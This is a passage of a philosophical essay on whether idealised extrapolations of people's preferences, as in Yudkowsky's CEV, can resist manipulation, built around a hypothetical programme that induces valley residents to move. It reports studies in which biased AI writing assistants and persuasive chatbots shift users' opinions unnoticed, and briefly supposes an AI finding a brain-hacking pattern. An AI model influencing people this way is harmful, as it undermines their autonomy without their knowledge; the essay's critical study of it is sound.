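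In the second set, one problem described a disease expected to kill 800 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a 1 in 4 chance of saving everybody and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Another problem concerned a nuclear accident. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die, though the outcomes were the same. Among philosophers, 79 per cent took the gamble when the outcomes were worded as deaths, and 32 per cent when they were worded as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

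Half of the participants were told to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and considering how they would respond if the case were described differently. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two boxcar cases alike, so the instructions did change how they answered. But the effects of order and wording were no smaller for them. Nor were the effects smaller for philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or for those who said their opinion had been stable before the experiment. Someone who sincerely reports a settled view may therefore still be giving an answer that depends on which question came first. An extrapolation that considers arguments in sequence would face the same difficulty.

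This evidence has limits. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and on that reading it may be rational to answer the two wordings differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been the same whichever problem came second, but it wasn't. They also failed to replicate their 2012 finding that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle about using one person's death as a means of saving others. They found their main result surprising, and are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be swayed much. The study also tested only a minute or two of thought, far less than the years of reflection that some theorists imagine.

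### Writing assistants and warnings

Choice blindness experiments need an experimenter with glue or special software, but AI writing tools can influence opinions during ordinary work. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions told the model to argue that social media was good for society or, for another group, that it was bad. The model tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a reminder just before the participant's most recent sentence.

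Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. The side the model favoured affected both the posts and the writers' answers to a survey they took afterwards without the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, because a model might favour one side by accident, without its users or developers knowing. The survey took place in the same session, so it does not show how long the effect lasted.

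*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two experiments on 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that attitudes shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

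Most participants did not notice the AI's bias, and Scientific American reports that they tended not to notice that their own opinions had changed. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told the magazine that his team had warned people about the bias before and after writing, and "nothing helped". This is a more serious problem for introspection than the earlier results, because the warned participants had a reason to suspect their own opinions and still did not correct them.

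Another kind of disclosure seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots were less persuasive when they disclosed that they were trying to persuade. This may be because someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to change her mind can question its arguments as they arrive, whereas a writer accepts or rejects half-sentences while thinking about what to say next. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference. It is also unclear whether resisting made people better off. In that experiment, 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims passed the researchers' accuracy threshold, so some people who discounted them may have been ignoring good evidence.

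AI assistance also interferes when an observer tries to avoid the problem by reading what people write instead of asking them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that it made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing them. These were the two distortions that writers were least willing to accept. Letters in favour of the move could therefore make the residents' views seem firmer than they are.

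### Persuasion with accurate claims

An AI can also change people's minds openly in conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises large trials of this that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in 2025. They found that the number of facts in an AI's messages affected persuasion more than the model's size or whether it tailored its messages to the listener. An earlier study found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, so the evidence on tailoring is mixed. Hackenburg's team also found that the models and instructions that persuaded people most produced less accurate claims.

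Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (June 2026) reported four further experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length.

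More persuasive AI need not be less accurate. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 trials, and nearly all met the accuracy threshold. The researchers point out that they tested only one model at one point in time, so their result does not contradict the earlier finding. Newer models may be able to supply more information without losing as much accuracy.

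Someone who changes her mind because of accurate facts may have done just what an idealised procedure requires, and a large shift in opinion does not turn persuasion into manipulation. But a conversation full of facts might also work in other ways. A listener who cannot check 30 claims in ten minutes might give in to their number rather than their content, and a finding that more information is more persuasive does not show which of the two swayed her. The claims could also all be true and still present only one side, like the reports in the valley's news service.

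If someone asks a resident who has read those reports why she changed her mind, she can answer truthfully that the valley floods and the town has new clinics. Unlike the people holding the wrong photograph, she has not invented a reason, but she has no way of noticing the reports she never saw.

### What asking can detect

An idealised procedure would give people full information, including the facts about how their views arose, which is far more than these experiments gave them. How much those facts would help may depend on how specific they are. The Swedish voters learned at the end that someone had swapped their forms, and could see that the false score was not theirs. Some who had kept their voting intention were relieved, and one was glad not to be a social democrat after all. The people who used the writing assistant learned only that the AI had been biased, which did not tell them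 how much of their present opinion to discount. Showing the valley residents every report the news service had left out would be more specific than a general warning, but it would not show them what they would think after ten years of balanced news.

Strandberg and colleagues told participants about the altered answers only after the final survey, so they did not measure whether the old views came back. An experiment that revealed the alteration and then surveyed people again a week later would be closer to an extrapolation. Testing more varied groups would also help, since most participants in the lasting-change experiments were young adults at a Swedish university.

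The experiments also took minutes, whereas the authority's programme ran for ten years. The residents may be less likely to notice a gradual change, because they never see an answer that clashes with one they gave moments earlier. But they also have ten years to compare their experiences and to see that the neighbours who praise the town keep getting the good jobs.

Asking people whether a view is their own can still be useful if some of them notice when it was induced. Suppose that 700 residents changed their minds, 350 for good reasons and 350 because of the programme. Suppose also that half of the induced residents notice, which is about the rate at which participants in the lasting-change experiments corrected their altered answers, and that one in ten of those who had good reasons wrongly suspects the programme. Then 210 residents would disown their approval, and 83 per cent of them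 would be right. The other 490 would call the view their own, but the programme would have induced it in 36 per cent of them. If only 22 per cent of the induced residents noticed, as with the voters' altered answers, 588 residents would call the view their own and the programme would have induced it in 46 per cent of them, which is hardly better than the 50 per cent the observer started with. An observer could reasonably discount disowned approvals, but would need other evidence about the rest, such as a record of what the residents had read and who had paid them.

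## Extrapolating from the person before or after the influence

People often can't tell which of their views came from someone else, so an observer who questions the valley residents in year ten will miss much of what the programme did. An extrapolation might avoid this problem by starting from the residents as they were before the programme began. Whatever they came to want during the ten years would then not affect the result. Yudkowsky's account of the word "right" gives one reason for choosing the earlier starting point.

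### The murder pill

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky describes two ways of understanding the word "sexy". It can stand for a function with two inputs, a person and an object of admiration. This function applies the person's taste to the object, so the answer may change when the person does. The word can also stand for one particular taste, so that the object is the only input. Yudkowsky thinks "right" takes only one input. When he calls an act right, he is applying a particular standard, which covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and much else.

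The standard includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them, as well as his present opinions, so his present values only approximate it and he can be wrong about what is right. Nobody could write it down in full, but an extrapolation of his mind could approximate it.

Yudkowsky then imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. Let E(m) be the result of extrapolating a mind m, and let m₀ be his mind before the pill. The two readings of "right" are:

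- Two inputs: an act is right if E(m) favours it, where m is whatever mind he has at the time.
- One input: an act is right if E(m₀) favours it, whatever mind he has at the time.

The pill could make killing right with two inputs but not with one, because taking it now cannot change the mind he had before. He might go on to kill people, but Yudkowsky says something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

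### "As we actually are"

Philosophers who define value by people's attitudes have a similar device. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This seems to imply that cruelty would have been good if we had been disposed to value it. Lewis denied that his theory quite implies this, but admitted that it "comes too close for comfort". A theorist can block the implication by defining the good as what we, as we actually are, would value under ideal conditions. Philosophers call this rigidifying the definition, because it then refers to our actual dispositions even when applied to situations in which we would have different ones.

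Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, considers a world where something in the atmosphere makes people approve of torture for fun. If the people in that world determine what is wrong there, torture for fun is permissible. Under a rigid definition, a fixed set of people determines what is wrong instead, so torture for fun remains wrong and the people who approve of it are depraved.

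Vallentyne argues that rigid theories are a form of objectivism, although they seem to base morality on human attitudes. If "water" means whatever has the chemical structure of the clear stuff in our rivers, the word refers to H₂O, which would still be water if the rivers ran with something else. In the same way, a fixed set of reactions only picks out some feature of actions, such as causing pain, and wrongness consists in that feature. This may disappoint a theorist who wanted people's attitudes to settle what is good, but it also explains why a rigid theory resists manipulation. Changing people's reactions later does not change what is wrong.

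López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, prefers the flexible version of Lewis's theory, which leaves out "as we actually are". Few people would insist that *The Simpsons* would still be funny if everyone's sense of humour changed completely, and he thinks goodness works the same way. His example is a lie that a man called Santi tells him. If we would value the lie after reflection, it is good, but he thinks it would not have been good if we had been stricter about lying. This is easier to accept about one lie than about the murder pill.

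López de Sa's argument from motivation is stronger. He thinks that part of what it means for something to be good is that we would want it after suitable reflection, setting aside weakness of will. A rigid definition breaks this link, since a person who had taken the pill could know that killing was wrong and still have no wish to avoid it, even after reflecting. Likewise, the residents of year ten, who have to live with the decision, might have no wish to follow a verdict extrapolated from the residents of year zero.

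### The valley from year zero

Extrapolating from year zero differs from counting the 200 people who approved then. Suppose another 250 residents (an invented figure) would have come to approve if they had read accurate reports about both places and nobody had offered them honours or jobs. The extrapolated figure is then 450. It includes the resident who learned that the valley floods and drew her own conclusion, because she would also have learned this from the accurate reports. If the authority doubled the honours, actual approvals might rise from 900 to 990, but the extrapolated figure would still be 450. An authority that had to rely on this figure would gain nothing from a programme designed only to change people's answers.

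The repair works only if the extrapolation also leaves the programme out of the ten years it simulates. It must specify a time too, because "as we actually are" means the unaltered mind in Yudkowsky's example, where the pill is imaginary, but the valley programme really happened, and by year ten the residents as they actually are have been through it. Yudkowsky would base CEV on the people alive when the programmers set it up. If that date were known in advance, anyone who wanted a particular result would have a reason to influence people before then.

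### Earlier influences

By year zero, parents, teachers and neighbours had already influenced what the residents wanted. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky discusses Bob, who grew up Christian and no longer thinks that this influence should affect his moral views. It still distorts how he weighs the considerations about abortion, without his knowing it, and he concludes that abortion is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks Bob may be mistaken about his own morality, because his morality is whatever his standards would imply if he applied them correctly. So an extrapolation could remove the influence of his upbringing on the grounds that Bob himself rejects it. It could do the same for a resident who no longer believes her family's teaching that leaving the land is shameful, but still feels ashamed at the thought of leaving.

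This doesn't help if Bob's upbringing also taught him which influences to accept. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can step outside every influence, since evolution produced the brain we use to question them. Someone who discarded every part of herself that had an untrustworthy origin would have nothing left to judge with. He recommends examining each part of oneself using all the others. This is reasonable advice for Bob, but a resident who followed it in year ten would be examining the programme with values it had given her.

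A better reason to start from year zero is that nobody had yet influenced the residents in order to get their consent to the move. They were already under other influences, and their parents may have taught them false or harmful things, but not with this decision in mind. This reason would fail if local landlords had spent a century praising attachment to the soil to keep their farmhands from leaving. An observer would then need an earlier starting date, or a condition on how a preference was formed, like the historical conditions that some philosophers place on autonomy.

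### The later person can use the same rule

If "right" refers to an extrapolation of the speaker's mind at the time of speaking, then when a resident uses the word in year ten, it refers to an extrapolation of the mind she has after the programme. She can say that a pill to restore her love of farming would not make it right to stay, just as her younger self could say that the programme would not make it right to move. Lewis's definition has the same difficulty. López de Sa takes the "we" in it to mean everyone who is disposed to value things as the speaker does, so a satisfied resident's "we" would include her satisfied neighbours.

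A reader commenting under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* made a similar point, writing that he would believe exactly the same about any other consistent system if he held it. Yudkowsky replied that the reader would instead believe, correctly, that the other system was "frooter", an invented word for whatever that system ranks highest, but that "frooter" does not mean "better". On this view, the younger and older resident may both be telling the truth, because they mean different things by "right".

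That leaves a third party, such as a court or an AI, with no reason to consult one rather than the other. Yudkowsky could say that the third party should use its own standard, since it must also mean something by "right". But the result would then depend on the values of whoever built the AI, which Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid.

Always preferring the earlier person would also give the wrong answer about Sharon, the painter with depression. Like the man who takes the murder pill, she would refuse the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Yudkowsky allows that some such changes are welcome. He says he would take a pill to repair a damaged ability to care about other people, and that a psychopath who would choose such a pill when fully informed still shares a morality with the rest of us.

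This suggests asking whether the earlier person would accept the change after reflection. Sharon might accept the medication once somebody explained its benefits. The residents might refuse a programme of slanted news if they heard an honest description of it beforehand. But the answer depends on how far their reflection goes, and someone may refuse a good change because she can't imagine what it would be like. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could justifiably force the pill on a psychopath, but leaves the question for another time.

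### America in 1800 and 2000

A fixed starting point might also prevent moral growth. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but other people would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to accept what they saw as a few people's opinion that black people were persons. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects something about the far future to horrify us too, however good that future is.

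Yudkowsky makes the comparison when he considers whether programmers should inspect the extrapolated outcome before letting the AI act on it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer yes or no. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future but doesn't settle the question. He also worries about trusting the AI without anyone looking at the outcome.

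An extrapolation that starts from the people of 1800 would include the facts and arguments that might have changed their minds, so it could reach a conclusion that most of them rejected at the time. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how far an extrapolation has gone. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result if someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she could not understand it at all. Acceptance of interracial marriage was probably at a medium distance for many abolitionists. A Last Judge from 1800 would see the result without going through that education, and so might veto it.

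However, distance doesn't distinguish growth from manipulation, because the residents' approval of the town also came after ten years of classes. Some moral changes may depend more on experience than on argument. An American of 1800 might have accepted interracial marriage only after years of living near happily married interracial couples. An extrapolation could simulate those years, but someone would have to choose what kind of society to simulate, and the authority would recommend its own.

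The earlier person's horror may also be weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of possible futures are good, and that a Last Judge from 1800 would reject 80 per cent of the good ones and 95 per cent of the bad ones. If the judge rejects a future, the probability that it is good falls only from 50 to 46 per cent. If the judge approves of one, the probability rises to 80 per cent. In the valley, by contrast, disapproval was the more informative answer. An observer learns most from the judgement that the person was less likely to give.

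But even the judge's approval loses value, as in Armstrong's marketing worlds, if the programmers can keep generating futures until the judge says yes. Yudkowsky compares this to gerrymandering and would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

### Adaptive preferences

The valley residents at least had wishes of their own before the programme. Someone who has adjusted since childhood to a narrow set of options may never have had different wishes. In *Utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster criticised utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. His example was the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. By the utilitarians' measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him,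 because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them.

In the usual version of the story, the fox falsely believes the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. He might instead have stopped wanting grapes, or come to want not to eat them. In either case, he would not be mistaken about the grapes, so an extrapolation that only added information would not change his preferences.

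Elster distinguished this sort of adaptation, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberate character planning. A runner with a permanent knee injury might take up swimming and set out to enjoy it. If we extrapolate from the runner as she was when she made this plan, we can find that she wanted the change. With adaptation, the person may never have chosen the change. But a planned change can still be under outside control. A resident who expects soldiers to come and move her might deliberately teach herself to like the town, and the authority would still have caused this by removing her other options.

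Elster also contrasted adaptation with learning. If a woman moves to a city and comes to prefer it, but prefers the country again once she returns there, she has probably only been adapting to wherever she lives. If she has learned something about the two places, her new preference should last. This distinction could help an observer understand a resident who has tried both. But she might also keep preferring the city after going home because she is still ashamed of farming, so a lasting preference doesn't necessarily come from learning.

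One could also ask what a person who has adapted to poor options would have wanted if she had grown up with better ones. But a woman who left school at ten might have become a nurse, a politician or a contented farmer, depending on her options and whom she met, and she would have wanted different things in each case. To choose among these possible lives, an observer has to decide what kind of upbringing she should have had.

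Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader make that judgement openly, by appealing to a standard of human flourishing. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a brick worker in southern India who did heavy work for less pay than men. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum judges Jayamma's situation by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and having some control over her surroundings, and does not treat Jayamma's acceptance as decisive. People may still decline what the list protects, as when someone with enough food chooses to fast.

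In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader gives the person's own judgement a larger role. She looks for preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they would probably give up in better conditions. She argues that outsiders who suspect such a preference should discuss it with the person who holds it, because they may have misunderstood that person's reasons.

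Nussbaum's approach would require an extrapolation to have a list of goods as well as a starting point. Khader's would also allow it to predict what the person would want after living in better conditions, and if she still held the preference, that would count against its being adaptive. Both approaches would detect a programme that made residents content to live without a doctor. They would be less useful if the valley and the town both offered a decent life, because the authority could then change which one people preferred without leading them to accept anything less.

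Donald Bruckner and Dale Dorsey object to discounting preferences just because they are adaptive. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that an adaptive preference can give someone good reason to act if she endorses it on reflection. Not just any reflection is enough, since people can endorse irrational preferences, but he thinks requiring fully critical reflection with full information about the alternatives would be too demanding. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dorsey argues that a preference's being adaptive has no significance of its own, and that anything wrong with the preference must lie elsewhere.

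These defences seem right about ordinary life. People come to love the town where they found work and the hobbies they could afford, and it would be strange to discount all of these preferences. Following Bruckner, we could start from the adapted person and ask what she endorses. Following Dorsey, we would not need to know whether she had adapted, and could look for other faults in her preferences, such as a basis in false beliefs or a conflict with her deeper values. But a thorough programme could give the residents views that they endorse, that rest on true beliefs and that fit their other values. Neither test would then find anything wrong in year ten.

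### Weighing past and future selves

The discussion so far has assumed that an extrapolation must start from either the earlier person or the later one. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, suggests a way to include both. It summarises an argument from his book of the same name, which he wrote after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued, so he could not tell whether to consult his present values or the ones he would have as a parent. His answer was to treat himself as a collective of his past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions on behalf of them all, much as an official does for the public.

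Pettigrew gives different reasons for listening to different selves. Future selves have a claim because the decision will affect them. Past selves have one if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. Perhaps the present self may also give its own values slightly more weight. These reasons don't determine exactly how much weight each self should have, but they could still make it rational to adopt a child without wanting to at the time.

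The essay doesn't consider selves that somebody else has engineered. If being affected is enough to give a future self weight, the residents of year ten have a claim too, since they will be the ones living in the town or the valley. The authority can take advantage of this. Suppose a resident's earlier self values staying at 8 and moving at 3, and her later self values staying at 2 and moving at 9. If the later self has weight w and the earlier self has the rest, then

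Value of staying = 8(1 − w) + 2w = 8 − 6w

Value of moving = 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

Moving scores higher than staying if w is more than 5/12, or about 0.42. A more intense programme could leave her valuing moving at 20 and staying at 0, and then any weight above 0.2 would be enough. Limiting every self to a scale from 0 to 10 would raise this threshold to a third, but the authority could still affect the result unless the engineered self had no weight.

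Giving her no weight seems reasonable before the programme starts, when the authority is deciding whether to create a self who will approve of its plans. If her approval counted in favour of the programme, the programme would help to justify itself. When Pettigrew decides whether to become a parent, he also chooses partly on behalf of a self that the choice will create, but he is choosing about his own life, and nobody is designing his future self to approve of someone else's plans.

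By year ten the engineered self exists, and ignoring her is much harder to defend. She didn't run the programme, and forcing her to stay in a valley she had come to hate would make her suffer. Her happiness and plans should count in deciding where she lives now, even if her approval is weak evidence that the programme was legitimate. Her earlier self may have a claim too, particularly if that self spent years building the flood banks that made the valley habitable.

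Counting her interests gives the authority some of what it wanted, because it can change people so that they would be worse off if they stayed. Others could reduce this advantage without ignoring her interests. For example, a court could let her move to the town but stop the authority from taking her land, and make it pay for her return if she later changed her mind.

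## Which information and arguments an extrapolation may use

Whichever version of a resident an extrapolation starts from, someone has to decide which facts she learns, how and in what order, and which arguments she hears. The phrase "what she would want if she knew more" leaves these decisions open, and each one can change the answer.

### Brandt and Railton on being well informed

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the moral philosopher Richard Brandt gave an unusually detailed rule for testing desires against information. He wanted to replace questions about what is good with questions about what people rationally desire. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* describes the test, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt counted the desire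 as irrational if it could not survive this process, and as rational otherwise.

Brandt also listed influences that the process must not use. It relies "simply upon reflection on available information", so it excludes anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards or punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Sennett explains that Brandt thought each of these could bring in values alongside the facts. The list covers much of the valley programme, because honours and jobs are outside rewards and classes that praise town life use evaluative language. The process may use the reports of floods, which are information, but it would add the reports that the news service left out.

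Brandt's procedure could add facts about the town's floods only if somebody had recorded them. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas Peter Railton's theory appeals to full information. If the authority had kept anyone from recording the floods, Brandt's procedure might have nothing to add.

Desires that facts cannot change expose a more serious gap. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly when young that every attempt to remove them fails, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job would then have a rational desire to drink. Similarly, suppose that when a resident was six, her teachers made her ashamed of farming. If ten years of vivid facts would leave the shame in place, it passes the test. An authority that wants its manipulation to pass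 therefore has reason to engineer people's desires thoroughly.

Sennett suggests that a desire could count as rational if the facts would create or strengthen it, irrational if they would change it, and neither if they would not affect it. The resident's shame would then fall into the third category and have no special standing. But the facts might also have no effect on her love for her brother, and few people would want to discount that love.

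Railton's adviser must instead be "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" (quoted in Loeb 1995) and make no errors of reasoning, including about how to achieve his own ends. Because he is informed about himself, he knows how he came to have his desires. A resident's adviser would therefore know that the authority chose what she read and whom to promote. He could also wish the resident free of the shame even if he still felt it, because he advises the actual person instead of choosing for himself.

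Whether the adviser would wish this depends on what else the programme has changed. A resident who has come to see the classes as an education may learn how the authority planned them and be grateful for its effort. She has made no mistake about facts or means, which are the errors Railton's conditions rule out.

### Facts have no neutral presentation

Brandt intended the information to affect a person's desires through its content. Velleman (1988) objects that a person can grasp a fact only through some representation of it. Equally accurate representations of the same fact can affect her desires differently.

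After a flood destroys a barn, a resident of the valley might learn of it from a table of insurance claims, a photograph of drowned calves, or a neighbour's account of how everyone helped rebuild. The photograph might make her want to leave and the neighbour's account might make her want to stay, though neither is false. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't decide between them, because both are vivid. Brandt's ban on evaluative language doesn't either, because an account can dwell on the calves without using evaluative words.

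An extrapolation could show her all the accurate presentations. This should help when simple arithmetic shows that they are equivalent, as with the disease problem that swayed trained philosophers. It helps less with the barn, because she can't calculate how much of what she felt on seeing the calves was due to the flood and how much to the photograph. Someone would also have to choose the proportion in which she sees the presentations.

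### Experiences that change the judge

A person may be able to learn what a life would be like only by living it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Moving to the town could be both.

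Full information would have to include what every relevant experience is like. According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, he, Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb had all doubted that anyone could have such information. In Sobel's example, someone who has tried many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Likewise, an adviser who has sampled life in 20 towns no longer knows how any of them would seem to a woman who has never left her valley.

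*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) begins with choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life, where people come to value parts of whichever life they choose. Norlin's (1995) review of the article sets out two objections. One is that the adviser may not care about the same things as the person she advises. Suppose a woman upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs to empathise with them to understand the harm. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may have no interest in what this more sympathetic adviser wants for her.

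Rosati's other objection is that such an adviser may be impossible. Comparing licorice ice cream with peach is easy because eating either one leaves a person's tastes as they were. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser would have to change so completely to fully appreciate both lives that she might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

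One could try to avoid this by simulating each life separately and erasing the memory of it before the next. But somebody still has to compare the lives. If the judge gets all her memories back at once, she is someone who has lived many lives, and how she weighs them may depend on which memories come back most strongly. If she reads reports instead, she is again relying on somebody's description of the experiences. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) mentions a related complaint about Railton's theory, that the fully informed self is a significantly different person from the one whose good is in question.

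Norlin is not convinced that Rosati has proved the adviser impossible rather than hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require complete knowledge. A theory could require only what the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati herself might accept that.

Limiting the resident to information she can take in is sensible, because it keeps her recognisably herself, which full information might not. But it lets manipulation back in, because someone has to select what she learns, and full information requires no selection. An authority that made the selection might give her a year on the town's best street, arguing that she can't judge town life without having lived it.

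### True reports in a chosen order

Even two true reports can lead to different conclusions depending on which comes first. Let a resident's attitude run from −1, firmly for staying, to +1, firmly for moving. Suppose that each report has a target t and moves her halfway from her present attitude a towards it:

New attitude = (a + t) / 2

She starts at 0. A report of a flood in the valley has a target of +1, and a report of a flood in the town has a target of −1.

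| Order of reports | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley, then town | 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Town, then valley | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

She has the same information in both cases but ends up on opposite sides, because the last report has a weight of a half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Repetition, which Brandt recommended, makes this slightly worse. If she keeps reading the two reports in turn, her attitude eventually alternates between +1/3 and −1/3, so the result depends on when the procedure stops.

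Real people don't follow this formula exactly, and some are swayed more by what they hear first. The example shows only that accuracy doesn't guarantee a single answer. An extrapolation could impose a better rule that sets her attitude to the average of the targets of all the reports she has read, so that she ends at 0 in either order. But if ten reports favour moving and one favours staying, her average is 9/11, or about +0.82. The average also depends on how the news service divides the facts into reports. If it covers one valley flood in three reports, on a bridge, a barn and a school, a single report from the town leaves her at +0.5 instead of 0.

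A careful reasoner would ask how likely she was to see these reports if the valley flooded more often than the town, and how likely if it did not, instead of counting them. If she knew that the news service never mentioned floods in the town, she would learn nothing from its silence about them. Telling people how their information was selected can therefore protect their beliefs against slanted selection, if they reason well enough to use what they are told.

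It offers less protection to what they care about. Suppose the reports are about the valley's old graves and the town's music school instead. The resident already knows that both exist, and the reports change how much each matters to her. There is no way to calculate how much she would have cared about the graves if nobody had arranged for her to think about them.

### Arguments that hack the brain

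An extrapolation also gives people time to consider arguments, and some statements of the idea require that these arguments not hack the person's brain. The requirement is there because some things that could change a person's mind are not arguments, such as a moving pattern on a screen that happened to rewire whoever watched it. An AI told to find out what would change a person's mind might find such a pattern before it found any good argument.

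The proviso is clearly right about the pattern, but applying it to less exotic influences requires a definition of hacking. The three accounts of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (bypassing reason, trickery and pressure) are an obvious place to look for one.

If hacking means bypassing reason, the proviso excludes the pattern, along with drugs and hidden messages. It allows the slanted news, because residents who read the reports and conclude that the valley is dangerous are reasoning, and perhaps reasoning well. The proviso may also exclude too much. A resident who sits beside a dying neighbour might come to care more about living near a hospital without going through any argument. Railton wants the adviser to be vividly informed, and vivid experiences often affect people this way.

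Trickery accounts define manipulation by the state that the influence is meant to produce. A manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or to draw her attention to the wrong things. The news service counts as manipulative, at least if readers come away believing that the town never floods. The resident's shame about farming is harder to classify. It is faulty if farming is nothing to be ashamed of, but judging that requires knowing part of what she should value, which the extrapolation was supposed to determine.

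Defining trickery instead by whether the influencer thinks the resulting state is faulty could mean judging identical classes differently. An official who designs them while privately admiring farmers would be using trickery, but one who sincerely believes that farming is shameful would not. The definition also can't be applied to a simulation in which nobody intends anything and the order of the arguments is accidental.

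Accounts based on pressure cover the honours and jobs, as well as nagging, guilt trips and the threat of losing friends. An extrapolation can remove most of these by not simulating them. The news service would still have its effect, since reading a newspaper involves no pressure. Pressure also sometimes helps people think. For example, someone may face a good objection only because a friend keeps raising the subject.

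Excluding anything that any of the three accounts condemns would stop most of the programme, but it would also exclude the dying neighbour and the persistent friend. It would still admit a series of true, relevant and calmly presented arguments that someone had picked for their effect. An observer could add a reversal test, which counts against a method if it could just as easily have produced the opposite view. The honours fail this test, because the authority could have given them to farmers who stayed. Growing up somewhere also fails, since most people become fond of wherever they grew up, yet nobody calls that hacking. Some manipulative influences pass the test, such as a lie about a poisoned well, which works in only one direction.

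### Who decides what counts as an argument

Under the proviso, an argument might count as valid if it meets the standards the person herself accepts. This respects her judgement, but a resident who learned in class that older farmers are too sentimental to trust will dismiss their arguments. A person may also have no settled standard. Many people want their moral views to be consistent but also want to keep convictions that conflict, and they have never decided which matters more.

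An extrapolation could use the standards a person would accept after reflection, which avoids treating her present standards as infallible. But that reflection has to follow some standard too, and asking her to reflect on that standard raises the same question again. A committee would face a similar problem if it voted on a voting rule while its members disagreed about how to count the votes.

People's approval of the procedure that shaped them does not show that the procedure is sound, so it cannot stop the regress. Almost any procedure that changes people thoroughly can also make them approve of it. Suppose the authority's classes produce people who value the town and regard the classes as the best way to think clearly about it. If one of them asks herself whether the classes are a good form of reflection, she will conclude that they are.

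Somebody else could set the standard, as Brandt did when he excluded relaxation. His list of exclusions is reasonable, but it is a choice. Some people think most clearly when they are calm, and others see what matters to them only when they are angry or in love. A designer who prefers calm reflection needs a reason, and the facts that the extrapolation supplies don't include one.

### Running the extrapolation many times

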